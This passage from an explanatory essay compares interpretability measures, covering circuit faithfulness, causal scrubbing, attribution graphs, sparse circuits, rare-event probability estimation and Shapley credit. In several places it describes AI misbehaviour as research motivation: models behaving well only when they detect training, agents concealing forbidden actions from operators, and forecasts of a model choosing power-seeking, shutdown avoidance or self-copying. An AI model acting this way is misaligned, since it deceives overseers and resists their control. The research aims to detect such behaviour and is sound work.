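There were too many sets of heads to test them all, so the team tested a sample. Sets chosen at random gave small differences, and so did removing one whole class of heads at a time. A search that added heads to K one by one, each time choosing one that increased the difference, found sets with a difference of up to 3.09. This is also 87% of the full logit difference, but here a higher percentage is worse. The team could not interpret most of these sets, which mixed heads from several classes.

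Minimality, the third criterion, guards against padding. For each head v in the circuit, there must be some set K whose removal makes v matter:

minimality = |F(circuit without K) − F(circuit without K and v)|

The set K is needed because a backup head appears useless until the heads it backs up are removed. Every head in the circuit passed, but the standard was low, since the smallest contributions were about 1% of the full logit difference.

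The three criteria can give conflicting results. The team also tested a naive circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the fuller circuit's. Removing heads at random showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, which the faithfulness score alone could not show. Under the more aggressive search, both circuits did about equally badly.

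People who favour this view can also cite a prediction the team made from the circuit. The model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, so repeating the other name too should cause more errors. The team inserted a sentence that mentions Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", before the clause in which John gives something away. GPT-2 Small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence that repeated "John" instead had no such effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

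### Testing the description as well as the parts list

Faithfulness tests which heads are in the circuit. It does not test what the researchers believe those heads do, and the 87% would be the same if they had mislabelled every one. Redwood Research designed causal scrubbing to test the description itself. Its starting point is that a description of a mechanism implies a long list of changes that should make no difference. The procedure makes all of them at once:

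1. Write the description as a diagram showing which parts matter, what information each one carries, and which parts supply it.
2. Choose a text and start from the model's output, working backwards.
3. Where a part matters, replace its activity with its activity on another text, chosen so that the two texts agree on the information the part supposedly carries.
4. Where the description treats a part as irrelevant, replace its activity with its activity on a random text.
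5. Measure the loss with all the replacements in place, and average over many texts.

If the description is right, the replacements destroy nothing the model needs, and the loss stays where it was.

Redwood's researchers tried this on induction in a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks. Two heads in the second layer looked like induction heads. The textbook account of induction makes a claim about each of the three things that go into such a head:

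- The material it copies depends only on the token at the position it attends to.
- Its query depends only on the current token.
- Its keys depend only on the previous-token head's record of the token one place earlier.

To test the account, the researchers kept these three sources of information and replaced everything else the first layer sends to the induction heads with the corresponding values from an unrelated text.

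They measured the loss only at positions straight after tokens on a list, chosen because induction tends to help after them. To build the list, they compared two predictors for each token: one that used only bigram statistics, and one that also favoured whatever had followed the token earlier in the same text. They listed the token if the second predictor did better by a set margin. They did not check whether induction gave the right answer in each case, so the sample includes positions where it misleads.

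At those positions, the full model's loss was 0.160 nats. Replacing the induction heads' output with their output on another text raised the loss to 0.213. A description of the heads has to recover this difference of 0.053 nats. The replacement lowered the geometric mean probability of the correct token from about 85% to about 81%.

The textbook account recovered 35% of the 0.053 nats, or about 0.019. Each of its three claims did better when the team tested it alone. The researchers then loosened and refined the account:

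| What the account lets the induction heads use | Share of the 0.053 nats recovered |
|---|---|
| The textbook sources only | 35% |
| Also the other first-layer heads, but with attention patterns from an unrelated text | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, not just one, when forming queries and keys | 76% |
| As in the row above, with four first-layer heads left entirely unaltered for queries and keys | 91% |
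| As in the 76% row, with three of those heads treated in the queries as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |
| As in the row above, with a rule for when the previous-token head departs from its usual pattern | 89% |

Redwood gives 89% when introducing the experiment and 86% as its main result because the two figures are for slightly different accounts of the mechanism. *Causal scrubbing* reports the 86%. The extra three points come from the rule in the last row, which covers cases where the previous-token head often attends elsewhere, such as tokens that follow a quotation mark or the word "a".

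The 91% account has the highest score in the table but is not the best result. The researchers were dissatisfied with it because leaving heads unaltered avoids any claim about what those heads do. An account on which everything matters would permit no replacements and score 100%. The share of loss recovered therefore means little unless we know how much the account rules out. In a second experiment, on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, Redwood tested three claims together and recovered 72% of the performance. Leaving out one claim raised this to 84%, and leaving out a different one raised it to 88%.

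The percentage also depends on which positions the researchers choose. They report that their accounts recover less when they measure the loss on all tokens instead of the selected ones.

One of the authors later said their biggest regret was having thought they understood the scores. "I don't really know what those numbers mean", the author wrote in the comments on *Causal scrubbing*, and proposed judging an explanation by what people can do with it, such as constructing inputs on which the model fails. This seriously weakens the case for treating 35% or 86% as a measure of understanding. It matters less for comparing the two figures, since both use the same model, sample of text and denominator. The jump from 35% to 86% is good evidence that induction heads in this model draw on more than the textbook account allows.

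### Circuits that outperform the model

Causal scrubbing can also give a bad description too high a score, as its inventors acknowledge. Some parts of a model limit how much it relies on a rule of thumb. On prompts where the rule works, these parts only make the model's predictions worse, so a description that omits them can make the scrubbed model look better than it should. The same effect probably explains the naive name circuit's excellent faithfulness, since that circuit lacks the heads that make the right answer less likely.

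According to Mueller and colleagues, the trouble is that researchers use the word faithfulness for two different aims. Some want the parts that help the model do the task. Others want every part that affects the task, including those that hurt. Their benchmark starts from one formula, which is the recovered fraction with a logit difference in place of loss:

faithfulness = (score of circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of full model − score with everything ablated)

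The score is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer that would be right for the contrast prompt. The team measures faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plots it against size. They summarise the curve with two numbers. The integrated circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and zero is best. If a circuit outperforms the model and has a faithfulness of 1.3, the extra 0.3 raises the performance ratio but counts as error in the distance.

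Averaging over sizes also stops a researcher from reporting only the size at which a circuit looks best. A 2025 contest in finding circuits, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), used both numbers.

On Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, random circuits had a distance of about 0.74 on every task. The best methods reduced this to 0.01 for name completion and 0.00 for arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits. For school science questions, the best distance was 0.11 on the easy set and 0.18 on the hard set. Compact circuits match the model almost perfectly on the tasks that researchers have studied most, but less well on questions closer to what people ask. This is a problem for a view that recommends sharp tasks, because the sharpness may partly explain why the circuits seem to match so well.

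A low distance also does not guarantee that a method finds the true circuit. The most direct method, which replaces each connection in turn and measures the effect, had the lowest distance of all on GPT-2 Small's name task, at 0.02. But in a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, the same method ranked true connections above false ones only 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They suggest that it may have done poorly because it tests connections one at a time and because it was run on few examples, since it is slow. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports that small changes to the ablation can also shift faithfulness scores considerably.

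### When the behaviour is a single prompt

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* explains the narrowest possible behaviour, a single prediction on a single prompt. It replaces the MLP blocks with a substitute that breaks the model's activity into features. An attribution graph for the prompt then shows which features were active, which of them activated others, and how they raised the logit of the predicted token. Where the substitute's output differs from the real MLP output, the paper adds the difference to the graph as an error node, which affects other nodes but is itself unexplained.

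With the errors added back, the graph reproduces the model's output exactly, so agreement with the output is no test. The researchers count how much of the graph depends on errors instead. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives concise definitions of the two scores:

- The completeness score is the fraction of the inputs to the graph's nodes that comes from features or from the prompt's tokens and not from errors, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. It has nothing to do with the completeness criterion for the name circuit.
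- The replacement score is the fraction of paths from the prompt's tokens to the output that pass only through features.

One graph in *Circuit Tracing* has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The replacement score is lower because it counts only paths with no errors at any step. If features supplied 80% of the input at every step, 64% of two-step paths and 41% of four-step paths would be free of errors. An alternative substitute that handles each layer separately scored 0.78 on completeness for the same prompt but only 0.37 on replacement, probably because it produces longer chains of features.

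Even a graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it to make it easier to read and count whatever they remove as error. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Pruning it to 55 nodes, the default setting, lowered the score to 0.70, and pruning it to 27 lowered it to 0.58.

Neither score measures whether the graph contains the interesting part of the computation. For example, given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally". Induction works by attending to the right earlier token, but the method takes the attention patterns as given, so the graph omits the mechanism of induction, which is what made the model attend to "Sally". The path from the first "Sally" to the output can still count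 as fully explained, because it can run entirely through features.

The substitute may also reach the right output by different steps from the real model's. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same sorted list in different ways. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model with a known circuit to show that the kind of substitute Anthropic uses can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps and still match the behaviour. Anthropic's team therefore perturbs features and checks whether the real model responds as the graph predicts. The agreement was reasonable one layer after the perturbation but much worse in later layers.

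### Fixing the score and counting the parts

One can also decide in advance how well a circuit must perform, then measure how small it can be. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using models they trained on Python code and designed to be easy to interpret. During training, they forced most of the weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models, so that each neuron connects to only a few others.

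The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes (individual neurons and channels, much finer units than heads) that kept the average loss at 0.15 with all other nodes mean-ablated. A loss of 0.15 means the model gives the right continuation a probability of about 86%. At any given loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

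The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to describe in full. At the opening quotation mark, an early MLP block produces two signals, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for its type. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark. The team also ran the opposite test, deleting only a circuit's few nodes from the model, and this severely damaged performance on the task.

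Predictions from another circuit are harder to dismiss than those from the name circuit. One model sets the number of brackets to close by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. If it works this way, a very long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. Very long lists did cause mistakes in both the circuit and the full model, and also in ordinary models of similar ability. A measure of average loss does not show where to look for such a failure.

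But small size and good performance do not prove that a circuit reflects a mechanism in the full model. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori then gave the pruning algorithm a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a sentence containing a man's name with "is" and one containing a woman's name with "when". There is no reason to expect the full model to contain a mechanism for this, but the algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of cases right. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

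In the circuits for sensible tasks, the parts also did not always do what they do in the full model. In the pronoun task, one important head attends strongly to the name in the full model. In the pruned circuit, it attends equally to all tokens and still succeeds, because the only signals left for it to copy are strong at names. In another circuit, one node distinguished questions from statements, which it does not do in the full model. Some circuits also failed on a type of prompt that the full model handles well but the search had not included.

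The step that rescales the residual stream before it becomes logits may be part of the explanation. Pruning shrinks the stream, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left, and a few nodes that each weakly promote the right answer can be enough to produce it. When Drori kept the rescaling fixed at the full model's values, circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss.

Drori attributes the problem to the pruning algorithm, not to sparse training. Drori also used zero ablation where Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, which may have made the problem worse. Outside sparse models too, an algorithm that searches many possible circuits for one with a low task loss will tend to find one, so the low loss is weak evidence that the model works the way the circuit does. Successful predictions about new inputs, like the one about long lists, are much better evidence because the search did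 not optimise for them. Gao and colleagues write that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

### How often the task comes up

People who prefer to measure loss across all text object that a high score on a chosen task doesn't show how often the task occurs. They are right, and no improvement to the scores described here would change that. The circuit's faithfulness would be 87% whether sentences like the ones about Mary and John made up a tenth of all text or almost none of it. Suppose such sentences require a name once in every 100,000 tokens, and the circuit reduces the loss by 3 nats each time. It then reduces the average loss by 0.00003 nats per token, about 1/340 of the reduction from head 10.7's direct effect alone.

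Defenders of the task view can answer that they never meant to measure how often a behaviour occurs. The 87% is a share of the model's performance on one task, and it misleads only if someone reads it as a share of the whole model. How often a behaviour occurs is also a poor guide to what people need to know. Gao and colleagues suggest building sparse models for narrow but important kinds of text, such as deception or refusal, because a complete account of a leading model would take too many resources.

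Wang and colleagues offer a more ambitious reply, comparing their circuit to the organisms that biologists study in detail for what they reveal about other species. Two findings give this comparison some support. The name circuit contains induction heads, which act on all kinds of text, and in this task they do something that earlier work had not described: they pass on the position of the first "John" instead of predicting the token that followed it. The team also found the backup heads because it was studying one behaviour closely enough to notice that removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Such findings can matter a great deal even if the sentences that led to them are rare, but they are about how models work and do not depend on the 87% figure.

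The objection is stronger when someone wants to add results up. Results in nats per token at least share a unit, whereas 87% of name completion and 90% of closing quotation marks are fractions of different totals. The circuits can also overlap. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Researchers could therefore explain 90% of each of a hundred tasks without knowing whether they had described a hundred mechanisms or the same few repeatedly.

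## The view that average loss gives rare dangerous behaviour too little weight

A mechanism's contribution to a model's average loss is the product of two numbers:

contribution to average loss = share of tokens where the mechanism acts × average change in loss on those tokens

The behaviour that most worries safety researchers can be so rare that the mechanism behind it barely changes the average loss. Suppose a dangerous behaviour occurs at one token in ten million, and its mechanism changes the loss there by 5 nats, making the dangerous token about 148 times as likely. The mechanism changes the average loss by 5 / 10,000,000 = 0.0000005 nats. A mechanism that lowers the loss by 0.05 nats per token on ordinary text has 100,000 times as large an effect on the average. A researcher who studied mechanisms in order of their effect on average loss might never reach the dangerous one.

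The researcher would probably not see the behaviour either. A sample of a million tokens has a 90% chance of containing no instance of it, and the researcher would need to sample 30 million tokens for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But if people used the model to write a trillion tokens a day, the behaviour would occur 100,000 times a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that, for this reason, events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent in deployment.

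Olsson and colleagues made a related point about ordinary skills when explaining why a visible bump in the loss early in training, when induction heads form, deserved attention. They wrote that many behaviours people find interesting, such as arithmetic, "would be microscopic on the loss curve". A change that shows up in an average over many thousands of tokens must affect many of them, but a model can learn to add without any visible change in its average loss.

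Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, applied the argument to sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder that captures only 50% or even 10% of a model's features might still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a nat.

### Skills in order of use

A theory of how models learn suggests how small that rise could be. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that what a model knows comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small algorithm, and the model has either learned it or not. In the simplest version, each token depends on at most one quantum, and every quantum saves the same loss when it applies. The quanta then differ only in how often they apply:

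frequency of the k-th most used quantum ∝ 1 / k^(1 + α)

A well-trained model learns first whatever lowers the average loss most, which here means whatever it uses most. After it has learned n quanta, its loss is:

loss = floor + constant × n^(−α)

Michaud and colleagues wanted to explain why average loss falls smoothly as models grow while particular abilities appear suddenly. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size, and α can be estimated from how loss falls with size. They measured α as 0.083 on Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes.

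Because the exponent is so small, the rarer quanta hardly affect the average loss. Removing the less-used half of a model's quanta would multiply its loss above the floor by 2^0.083, an increase of about 6%. Keeping only the most-used tenth would increase it by about 21%. So if the theory is right, a researcher could describe nearly all of what lowers the loss and still leave out nine tenths of the model's quanta.

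The theory also allows a model to learn things so rare that they barely affect the average loss. It assumes that a model learns a quantum once the training text contains enough examples of it. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, so something that occurs once in ten million tokens would have come up about 30,000 times. Whether 30,000 examples are enough is unknown, because the threshold is assumed rather than measured.

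Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data. They trained small networks on 500 subtasks, each to determine whether a particular set of three bits had an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks came up far more often than others. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, yet the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve when the data is built to have separate skills.

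The evidence from real text is weaker. In a sample of about 10 million tokens, the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes instead of at just one. If quanta exist, most tokens depend on more than one of them. Michaud and colleagues concede that learning may not be discrete.

They also clustered 10,000 tokens by how training on each one would change the weights, on the assumption that similar changes indicate a shared skill. The expected slope of cluster size against rank was −1.08, and the measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The smallest Pythia model already predicted all of these tokens with a loss under 0.1 nats, so the result is weak evidence about rare skills.

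Later work mostly keeps the idea of separate skills but questions the order in which networks learn them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another. This model predicts that loss falls at the same rate with training time as with network size, whereas the quantization model predicts that it falls faster with size. The domino model's prediction seems closer to published results. But if a skill's frequency is exactly inversely proportional to its rank, both models wrongly predict that larger networks do no better.

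*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the quantization model to training on limited text. Repeated passes over the same text do not create new rare skills, so the number of skills a model can learn depends on both the model's size and the amount of distinct text. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists findings that suggest skills depend on one another. Models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill. The paper also cites work that measured loss separately for different groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

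These disputes don't affect the frequency argument, which depends only on the multiplication at the start. The theory gives a reason to expect very many rare skills, each with almost no effect on the average loss.

### Training with other objectives

One argument for using average loss is that training minimises it. This is true of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text that people wrote. Companies then fine-tune the model on examples of the conduct they want and apply reinforcement learning, scoring its output and adjusting the weights to raise the score. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes work on methods, environments and datasets for training its assistant, Claude, to be helpful, harmless and honest. Much of an assistant's behaviour, including how it refuses requests, therefore comes from training that does not aim at low loss on web text.

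Loss on web text can even give such a mechanism's contribution the wrong sign. Suppose a mechanism makes an assistant refuse to explain how to make a poison, and the sample includes a web page on which someone asks for the instructions and gets them. The mechanism makes those instructions less likely under the model, so removing it lowers the loss, and the measure counts it as a defect. Other behaviour may not appear in the sample. If no web page resembles the log of an AI agent concealing a forbidden action from its operators, a mechanism that affects such concealment has a measured contribution of zero, however large its effect on the agent.

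A defender of average loss can answer the second problem by measuring it on conversations and agent logs instead of web pages. This is an improvement, but the dangerous behaviour is still rare in that data.

The company Goodfire published evidence that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. Removing the weakest 92% of certain neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. In response, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) asked in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which text to use, and wanted to see the same techniques tried on malicious prompts, nonsense, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and documents that developers emphasise in later training, such as the statements of principle they write for their models. If the full model's loss were 2 nats, a 2.9% rise would be 0.058 nats, which equals the combined effect of 116,000 behaviours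 like the one in the opening example.

Some interpretability teams have moved towards studying specific problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model does not reveal in its written reasoning, and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, such as attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Google DeepMind's team described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). An investigation of unwanted behaviour starts from an incident, regardless of how often similar incidents occur in a sample of text. However, these decisions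 about what to work on do not prove that average loss is a bad measure of a whole model.

### Measures that give rare behaviour more weight

The simplest alternative is to average over a chosen subset of text. On the tokens where the dangerous behaviour occurs, the mechanism in the opening example has an effect of 5 nats. That is a hundred times the effect of the 0.05-nat mechanism, if the latter helps as much on those tokens as it does on average. Redwood Research similarly measured induction only after tokens where induction tends to help. Researchers have to know about a behaviour before they can collect examples of it, so this approach works better for known dangers than for unknown ones.

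Another option is to keep all the text and weight each token by how much harm is at stake:

weighted effect = sum of (weight × change in loss) / sum of weights

Weighting ordinary tokens by 1 and dangerous ones by 100,000 raises the mechanism's score in the example from 0.0000005 to about 0.05 nats. The two mechanisms then look equally important only because of the chosen weight, which is a judgement about harm that no experiment on the model can settle. The score is also noisy, because it would depend on about three instances of the behaviour in a sample of 30 million tokens.

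Instead of averaging, a researcher can also measure how much ablating a mechanism changes the log-probability of a particular output on a particular prompt. The calculation is the same as for the loss saved at a single token, with the chosen output in place of the actual next token. If ablation cuts the probability of a harmful answer from one in 10,000 to one in a million, the effect is 4.6 nats, no matter how rarely anyone sends the prompt. It is hard to choose which output to measure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing instructions for making a dangerous substance. This takes a single run of the model, but it misses every other way of giving the same instructions. For comparison, they sampled many complete answers and counted those that contained a telltale keyword, which is closer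 to what matters but takes much more computation.

### Estimating what sampling cannot reach

Sampling fails when the output is rare enough. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports queries for which a harmful answer appears only after 10,000 or more samples. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

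They are partly motivated by the possibility that a model behaves well only when it detects signs that it is in training. Tests that resemble training would then never show the bad behaviour. They suggest testing such a model on a distribution of inputs broad enough to include, with some tiny probability, anything it might meet in deployment. The task would then be to estimate the probability of bad behaviour, which would be far too small to measure by sampling.

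Their experiments used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. The event was that a given token was the model's most likely next token. They ran each model on 2^32 inputs, about 4.3 billion, to find the true probabilities. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs, in which plain sampling would usually find no instance of the event.

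Two of their methods use importance sampling, which means drawing inputs from a different distribution that produces the event more often and correcting for the change:

estimated probability = average of (original probability of the input / new probability of the input), counting 0 when the event does not happen

For example, suppose the new distribution makes every triggering input 1,000 times as likely. If 66 of 65,536 sampled inputs trigger the event, each counts as a thousandth of a hit, and the estimate is about one in a million. There are two methods for building the new distribution. One adjusts the tokens at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that raise the target's logit.

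Importance sampling works only if it finds inputs that trigger the event. Wu and Hilton point out that this can be impossible even when the probability is easy to estimate. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but one could estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random.

They therefore also tried methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity. The main one records the activity just before the logits on many ordinary inputs and splits each record into a part along a direction that favours the target token and a part containing the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 records yield 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target. The method treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be.

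Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a loss, where lower is better, that depends on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the loss penalises falsely reassuring underestimates more.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Simple extrapolation from the gap between logits | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
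| Recombined internal activity | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, each position separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but even its scores were about as bad as if every estimate were ten times too high. The scores also overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because Wu and Hilton first rescaled each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would know in a real case. The events tested were single tokens on random inputs, while the behaviour people fear involves long outputs and plans.

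Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, dropped the rescaling and made the penalty for underestimates adjustable. They also proposed a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if the probability of reaching each of nine successive thresholds from the one before is one in ten, the probability of reaching all nine is one in a billion. When the penalty treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat recombination in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When the penalty for underestimates was much larger, recombination could do better, because it tends to overestimate. The choice of method therefore depends on whether a missed danger or a false alarm is worse.

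Other researchers have moved to larger models and complete answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling with a second, unsafe model that gives harmful answers more readily. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do without a second model by repeatedly shifting effort towards the unfinished answers that look most likely to turn harmful. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts cause ten open-weight models and two frontier models to consume extreme amounts of resources.

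All these methods estimate how often a whole model produces a behaviour. To measure how much one mechanism contributes to that frequency, a researcher would have to repeat the estimate with the mechanism ablated. If each estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten, a halving of the probability would be hard to detect unless the two errors are similar enough to cancel.

### Forecasting from a small test

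Jones and colleagues took another approach. They asked how bad the worst of many thousands of queries would be, given a test on a few hundred. For every query they measured an elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The forecast then takes three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
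3. Extend the line to a share of one in n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. The team tested it on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query in simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

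They also forecast misaligned choices by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under many different instructions about its role. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no instruction in the test had raised that probability above one half, which is when a forecast is most useful.

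A behaviour can also be likely to occur at least once across many queries, even when no single query is likely to produce it. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

The forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two distributions differ, and people trying to misuse a model will adapt their queries to it. The multiple-choice answers may also poorly predict what the model would do when free to act.

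### Rare conduct and common machinery

Defenders of average loss can reply, however the measurements are done, that a rare behaviour can be produced by mechanisms the model uses constantly. To write a deceptive message, a model needs grammar, facts about the reader and a record of what it has said so far, all of which it also uses in honest messages. If dangerous behaviour relies mostly on such shared mechanisms, a researcher who explains the mechanisms that reduce average loss the most will already have explained most of that behaviour.

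There is some evidence that mechanisms are this versatile. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found induction heads that did more than copy. One attended to the matching word in another language while the model translated. Another helped sort invented phrases into categories, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier phrases of the right category. Both heads also met the narrow definition of an induction head on repeated random tokens. These are a few selected examples, and none involves dangerous conduct. Michaud and colleagues found that predictions of most tokens improve at several model sizes, which also fits the idea that models combine shared skills, but fits gradual learning equally well.

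To test this reply, a researcher could rank mechanisms by their savings on general text, keep the top ones, ablate the rest, and run the trimmed model on prompts that trigger the rare behaviour. Suppose the full model misbehaves on 30% of these prompts. If the trimmed model has nearly the same average loss and still misbehaves on 28%, the top-ranked mechanisms are enough to produce the behaviour. If the average loss barely changes but the rate drops to 0.1%, the behaviour depends on ablated mechanisms that contribute little to average loss. Ablating the top-ranked mechanisms instead would prove little, because it would leave the model unable to write sentences at all, including deceptive ones.

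Researchers should also run the trimmed model on closely matched prompts that do not trigger the behaviour. Commonly used mechanisms might perform nearly all the computation needed to write a deceptive message, while a small, rarely used mechanism determines when the model writes one. The reply would then be right about most of the computation but would leave out the part that a developer most needs to find.

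## The view that interacting parts have no separate shares

If a deceptive message needs both a rare trigger and the commonly used machinery that composes it, removing either one prevents the message. A researcher could then credit each with 100% of the behaviour, and the shares would total 200%. Measuring on different text or giving rare events more weight doesn't fix this, because the parts still interact. A percentage for one part makes sense only if that part contributes about the same amount whatever the others are doing. Sceptics argue that this condition often fails in neural networks.

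### Two heads and four runs

Three hypothetical models each have two attention heads, A and B, that together lower the loss from 3 nats to 2. The models differ in how much one head lowers the loss without the other.

| Heads left running | Interchangeable heads | Interdependent heads | Independent heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.0 nats | 2.0 nats | 2.0 nats |
| One of the two | 2.0 nats | 3.0 nats | 2.5 nats |
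| Neither | 3.0 nats | 3.0 nats | 3.0 nats |

Suppose removing two heads together raises the loss by one nat. If the heads are interchangeable, removing either one alone doesn't change the loss, because the other is enough, so the shares sum to 0%. If the heads are interdependent, each is useless without the other, as an induction head is without the previous-token head that supplies its keys. Removing either one then raises the loss by the full nat, so the shares sum to 200%. Each head's share is 50% only if the heads are independent.

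Adding one head to the model with neither gives the opposite result, with an interchangeable head scoring 100% and an interdependent head 0%.

Two heads' shares of a reduction in loss can fail to add up to 100% even when the heads never influence each other. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens whose logits are equal without the heads, and each head adds 2 to the correct token's logit. The loss is 0.693 nats with neither head, 0.127 with one and 0.018 with both. Together the heads reduce the loss by 0.675 nats, but removing one raises it by 0.109, which is 16% of that reduction, so the two shares sum to 32%. If the effect were measured in logits, each head's share would be exactly half. Some interactions therefore come from the researcher's choice of scale and not from the parts influencing each other.

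### Averaging over every order

Game theory offers a standard way to divide a joint result. The Shapley value, which dates from 1953, treats the parts as players and gives each one its average contribution. Let v(S) be the loss saved when the players in set S are running and the other players are ablated. For n players:

Shapley value of i = sum, over all sets S without i, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

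Here |S| is the number of players in S. Player i's value is also the average amount it adds when the players join one at a time, taken over every possible order. The values always sum to the total saving, so as percentages of that saving they sum to 100%.

With two heads there are only two orders:

Shapley value of A = ½ × [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(B)]

For an interchangeable head this is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0, or half a nat. For an interdependent head it is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1, which is also half a nat, as is the value for an independent head. The Shapley values add up to the total but don't distinguish the three models. A researcher who knows only that head A has a 50% share cannot tell whether removing it would raise the loss by zero, half a nat or a full nat.

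Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, object that a redundant part can get a positive Shapley value. In their example, three variables form a chain, each after the first equal to the one before it plus noise, and the outcome is the last variable plus more noise. The last variable contains everything the other two reveal about the outcome, yet those two together receive 39% of the credit. They therefore replace the average over orders with the minimum, which is zero for both redundant variables.

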